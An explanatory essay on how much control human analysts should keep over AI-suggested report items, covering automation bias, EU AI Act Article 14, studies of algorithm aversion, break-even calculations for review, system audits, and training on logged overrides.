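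People can also accept a suggestion when they would otherwise have admitted that they did not know. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they did not know. When the researchers supplied wrong suggestions from an AI, people gave more answers and were much less likely to choose that option. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. An organisation that took the additional answers and higher confidence as signs of better work would have been badly misled.

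A test of suggested lists does not require planting errors. The software could hide a few randomly chosen suggestions from each analyst and record how many of the good ones the analyst adds unprompted. Suppose analysts keep 90% of the good suggestions they see and add only 30% of those the software hides. Then 60% of the good items depend on the suggestion, which corresponds to the gap between *k* and *a* in the recall formula. Doing the same for bad suggestions would show how many errors the software introduces that analysts would not have made themselves. Somebody independent would have to judge which suggestions were good, and the hidden ones would have to go back on the list for a final check before the report went out.

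## How much control should analysts keep?

Experts sometimes reject good suggestions and accept bad ones, so giving analysts more control can make a report better or worse. An organisation has four main options. It can give analysts the final say on every item, let them make only limited changes, have them check only the items where errors are likely or would be serious, or stop checking individual items and audit the system as a whole.

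### A final say on every item

Developers can't foresee every case. An analyst may know that a source has withdrawn a claim or that a client has already dealt with a risk. Analysts should not have to publish something they know is wrong. It is also fairer to hold them responsible for a report if they could have changed it.

Under the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee systems it classes as high-risk must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output in any particular situation, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the 2026 amendments. They must also be able to stop the system, understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias.

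This gives people the right to intervene but doesn't require them to check every result. Article 14 requires that only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. In those cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Most tools that suggest items for a report fall outside Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two ways for AI to count as high-risk. It can be part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment, or it can have a use listed in *Annex III*, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing or the courts. If organisations in the EU used the kinds of tool described in earlier sections, the rules would probably apply as follows.

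| Tool | High-risk? | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Test that rates job applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Risk score for bail decisions | Probably | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that assesses mammograms or heart sounds | Yes, if it needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Subject indexing, systematic reviews, shop stock, earnings forecasts | Not listed | – |

Under the dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected. The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only assists users or makes a product more efficient. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act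 After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in 2027 and sell it for years without having to comply with Article 14.

Annex III classifies systems by intended use, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a hiring tool off the list. But Article 6 exempts some listed systems that do not profile people, including those that only prepare for a person's assessment or improve work a person has finished. The exemption for preparation is questionable, because software that picks the evidence can influence the conclusion without recommending one.

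In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that research supports none of these approaches, because people often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it, so making people aware of the bias is a weak safeguard.

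Worse, a promise of human oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable. Officials can adopt the system on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, then blame that person when it fails. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the police operators, and the police chief blamed poor investigative work, despite having said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

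Green also criticises a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a risk score when sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it has to be good enough to justify those changes.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to publish a case for using one at all. It would also need experimental evidence that people can oversee the algorithm effectively. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Some uses would be prohibited no matter how well people supervised them.

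Supporters of Article 14 can reply that the EU does not rely on oversight alone, since the Act has other requirements for high-risk systems and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after a system has met them. Green does not propose abolishing the power to override. An organisation can let analysts refuse any suggestion without claiming that this makes the system safe. If it wants to make that claim, it should first plant errors and measure how many the analysts catch.

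### Limited changes

Analysts who are free to ignore a recommender may stop using it after seeing it make mistakes, even if it performs better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether giving people a little control over an algorithm's output would make them more willing to use it.

In the first of three studies, 288 people predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could make their own predictions or use those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions, 73% did.

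The second study, with 816 people recruited online, tested how much freedom was necessary.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

Two points of freedom attracted almost as many people as ten. Participants didn't use all the freedom they had, either.

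In the third study, 818 people made one set of predictions using an assigned method, saw how well they had done, and then picked a method for a second set. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly offered each person either limited or unlimited adjustments for the second set. Those offered limited adjustments made smaller errors on average. The average error was 17.9 points for people who chose limited adjustments, 18.2 for those who chose the unchanged model, 20.3 for those who chose unlimited adjustments, and 24.5 for those who chose to work alone.

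The difference between 17.9 and 18.2 is small enough to be due to chance, so the adjustments did little or no good. The benefit came from persuading people to use a model that predicted better than they did. An employer who can require staff to use the model may therefore gain little accuracy by letting them adjust it. But staff may resent being forced. Participants who had to accept the model's predictions in the first round were less satisfied, and only 12% of them chose to use the model unchanged in the second, compared with 30% of those who had been able to adjust it.

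A list is harder to adjust slightly, because an item is either on it or off it. The closest equivalent is a limit on how many items an analyst may remove, like the condition in which people could overrule half the predictions. Limiting additions would make less sense, because only additions can recover items the recommender missed. These are extrapolations, because the study participants were not professionals and did not edit lists.

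Limits also do harm when the analyst knows something important that the software does not, as Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge. Car-parts buyers who improved profits on new products would have been less useful under a tight quota. An organisation could relax the limit for new subjects, or let analysts exceed it if they give a written reason.

A very small amount of control may also do more to reassure people than to prevent errors. An analyst who can move a prediction by only two points cannot correct one that is wrong by 30. To encourage analysts to use a tool, a company might offer them this little control, but it should not tell readers that an expert has checked the results.

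### Review where errors are likely or costly

Checking items can introduce errors as well as remove them, so whether it helps overall depends on how accurate the list already is. Suppose, using invented rates, that a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong items and wrongly changes 5% of right ones. On average, this reviewer would improve a list with many errors but worsen one with very few.

| Right items per 100 before review | Wrong items corrected | Right items spoiled | Net gain in right items |
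|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 90 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 95 | 3 | 4.75 | −1.75 |
| 99 | 0.6 | 4.95 | −4.35 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. As the software improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more right items to spoil. Review breaks even when

c·(1 − p) = s·p, or p = c/(c + s)

where p is the share of items that are right, c is the share of wrong items that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of right items that the reviewer spoils. Here the break-even point is 0.60/0.65, or about 92%. For review to break even on software that is right 99% of the time, this reviewer would have to spoil no more than about 0.6% of the right items.

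Counting the time spent on review lowers the break-even point. If checking takes a minute per item, reviewing 100 items, 90 of which are right, takes 67 minutes for each additional right item. If a right item is worth only 30 minutes of someone's time, review is no longer worthwhile once about 87% of items are right.

The break-even point rises again, to about 98%, if leaving in a wrong item does five times as much harm as spoiling a right one. Counting the reviewer's time at the same rate lowers it to about 97%. If spoiling a right item is five times worse, the break-even point falls to about 71%, even without counting the reviewer's time. The second case may apply to a team screening studies for a review, because a wrongly excluded study is lost to the review, while someone will probably notice an irrelevant one later.

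A list that is accurate overall can also contain groups of items that deserve review. Suppose that 80 of 100 items are easy and 98% of them are correct, while only 75% of the other 20 are correct. The whole list is 93.4% correct, so checking everything would lose about 0.7 correct items. Checking only the 20 difficult items would gain 2.25 correct items and take a fifth of the time.

This assumes that the reviewer does as well on hard items as on easy ones, but items that are hard for the software may be hard for people too. If the reviewer corrected only 30% of the wrong items in the hard group and wrongly changed 10% of the right ones, the gain would disappear. An organisation therefore needs to measure how well its reviewers do on the items it plans to send them.

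A company can also reserve review for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes such an arrangement at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, where AI agents handle much of the routine work of maintaining recommenders for three lines of business. When an agent diagnoses a problem and proposes a change to the settings, a person decides whether to apply it.

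The developers kept people in this role partly because some of the agents' diagnoses sounded reasonable but broke business rules that the agents had no access to. People also knew things that nobody had recorded for the software, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze. Those are good reasons to have people decide, but the evidence that this approval process works is thin. The developers had tried it for only eight days, in 16 runs with test users. Selective review may also take considerable time. Ao and colleagues estimate that keeping such systems running takes 40 to 80 hours of review a month for each line of business.

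Any selective scheme requires somebody to know where the errors are before looking for them. At the National Library of Medicine, for instance, a clinical trial may miss review because neither the software nor the publisher labelled it as a trial. Reviewers can reduce this problem by also checking a random sample of the items that no rule selected. If they check 300 and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors among the unselected items is below 1%. If they find errors, they can extend the rules.

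### Decisions and creative work

The break-even example does not show how often real people improve on software. Of the two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, the 2024 one covers mostly older AI and the 2026 one covers generative AI. They share almost no studies. The table gives their average differences in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
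|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 better (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone or AI alone | 0.23 worse (0.07 to 0.39) | 0.35 worse (0.18 to 0.52) |

In the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better partner alone on tasks that involved making decisions, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content. The 2026 analysis suggests that this is because a person has less to add when the AI is much stronger. The AI alone beat people alone by a wide margin on decision tasks, while the two were about equally good on creation tasks.

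Keeping or removing a suggested item is a decision, while writing a report is creative work, so these results give some reason to protect analysts' control over the text more than their control over each tick box. The expert who edited SmartBook's summaries, for example, deleted little and added a lot. But an analyst who has information the software lacks may still make better decisions.

In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI divided the work. This fits the idea of sending people only the items where they can help. But the researchers tested many such factors, and the association between dividing the work and outperforming the better of the two alone was not especially strong (p = 0.031). The experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

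Explanations from the AI were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. Green, by contrast, cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations. Both can be true, because if the AI is usually right, trusting it more will raise people's average score even though they accept more of its mistakes. An organisation that relies on people to catch those mistakes should therefore not assume that explanations will help.

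### Audits of the whole system

Analysts who only approve or reject individual recommendations are unlikely to find some faults. At Tencent, for example, staff could set a weight that determined how prominently each product appeared. An agent compared these settings with the live system and found one product whose actual weight was 67 times lower than its setting. Anyone adjusting that product would have had much less control than the screen suggested.

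Green's framework allows mostly or fully automated decisions when the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests and the decision needs little discretion. People might still supervise the system, but Green warns that too much involvement could make the decisions worse. Subject indexing is closer to this kind of decision than sentencing is, because indexing errors are usually reversible and the vocabulary has written rules.

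The 2026 meta-analysis itself used this approach. AI agents screened 15,495 records, read 2,403 papers in full and extracted data from the 420 they included. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages and had an AI agent from a different model family check a larger sample.

Even if all 30 decisions in a sample were right, the true error rate could be almost 10%. Rare omissions are even harder to detect. If the agents wrongly rejected 1% of the records they screened out, about 130 papers that deserved a full reading would be missing. A random sample of 30 rejected records would have a 74% chance of including none of them. Vaccaro and colleagues describe their checks as small and call for larger, independent audits.

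Even a good audit measures errors without correcting most of them. If an audit finds that 2% of benefit decisions are wrong, people outside the sample who were wrongly denied benefits still don't get their money. Letting them appeal only partly solves this. Green points out that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, some of whom won't know they can appeal.

Audits alone suit a library catalogue much better than decisions about people's rights. When an audit of a catalogue reveals a recurring error, staff can often find the other affected records and correct them together. For high-risk systems in the EU, audits alone would not be enough once Article 14 applies, because overseers must be able to override the output in particular cases.

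Before a system goes into use, its owner should also decide what error rate in an audit would lead them to suspend it or bring back item-by-item review. Otherwise, having already dismissed the reviewers, they may be tempted to explain away a bad result.

### Learning from logged overrides

Developers may be able to use an analyst's corrections to improve the recommender. If so, a review that makes the current list slightly worse could still improve every later one.

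*Nearest but Not Dearest* (Sandler, 2026) describes an attempt to do this at Feed.fm, which supplies licensed music to apps. Its software suggests tracks that sound similar to a starting track, called a seed. Four professional curators judged three suggestions for each of 400 seeds. They rejected 38% of the suggestions and gave a reason for each rejection.

Different reasons for rejection needed different fixes. In 55% of rejections, the track differed too much in style, tempo or mood. In another 37%, the problem was context, as when the software matched a modern electro-funk track with a Christmas standard. Feed.fm fixed the contextual problems in days by adding rules based on language, season and similar information. To reduce the mismatches in style, tempo or mood, it spent weeks training the software to measure similarity more as the curators did. If the log had recorded only that a curator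 rejected the Christmas song, developers might have wasted effort correcting a measure of sound that was working properly.

About a month later, curators judged suggestions for the same seeds again and rejected 29%. Both rounds had complete judgements for 269 seeds. Of these, 76 improved, going from at least one rejection to none, and 27 worsened, going from none to at least one.

Chance alone would normally move about as many seeds in each direction, so the curators' judgements almost certainly shifted. But without a control group, the study could not show why. The change was not hidden from the curators, who may have become more lenient. Feed.fm had also introduced both remedies together, and it tested the software on the same seeds whose judgements it had used for training. A better test would have kept the old system for a random half of the seeds, added some new seeds, and hidden from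 the curators which system had made each suggestion.

The curators' judgements were also imperfect training data. When two of them judged the same 134 suggestions, they disagreed on 36, and three quarters of those disagreements concerned style, tempo or mood. Feed.fm used judgements of style, tempo and mood to retrain its measure of similarity. The curators disagreed less about context, so the simple rules were based on more consistent judgements and also required fewer resources.

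Training on overrides becomes riskier as a recommender improves. In the break-even example, 43% of the reviewer's changes are mistakes when 90% of items are right, 61% when 95% are right, and 89% when 99% are right. A program trained to imitate these changes would eventually learn mostly errors. In practice, overrides by car-parts buyers, hiring managers and bail judges made results worse on average.

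The items that analysts leave unchanged can mislead developers too. In Anthropic's experiment, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, although that option had been set by a coin flip. A developer who treated every accepted suggestion as confirmation would be training the recommender partly on its own recommendations.

Some overrides are right when the analyst makes them but wrong later. If an operator at Tencent rejects a change because of a regulatory freeze and nobody records the reason, the software may learn to avoid that change even after the freeze ends. Developers should record whether the reason for each override is temporary. Before they train on the log, they should also have someone recheck a sample of the analyst's and the software's choices without knowing which are which.
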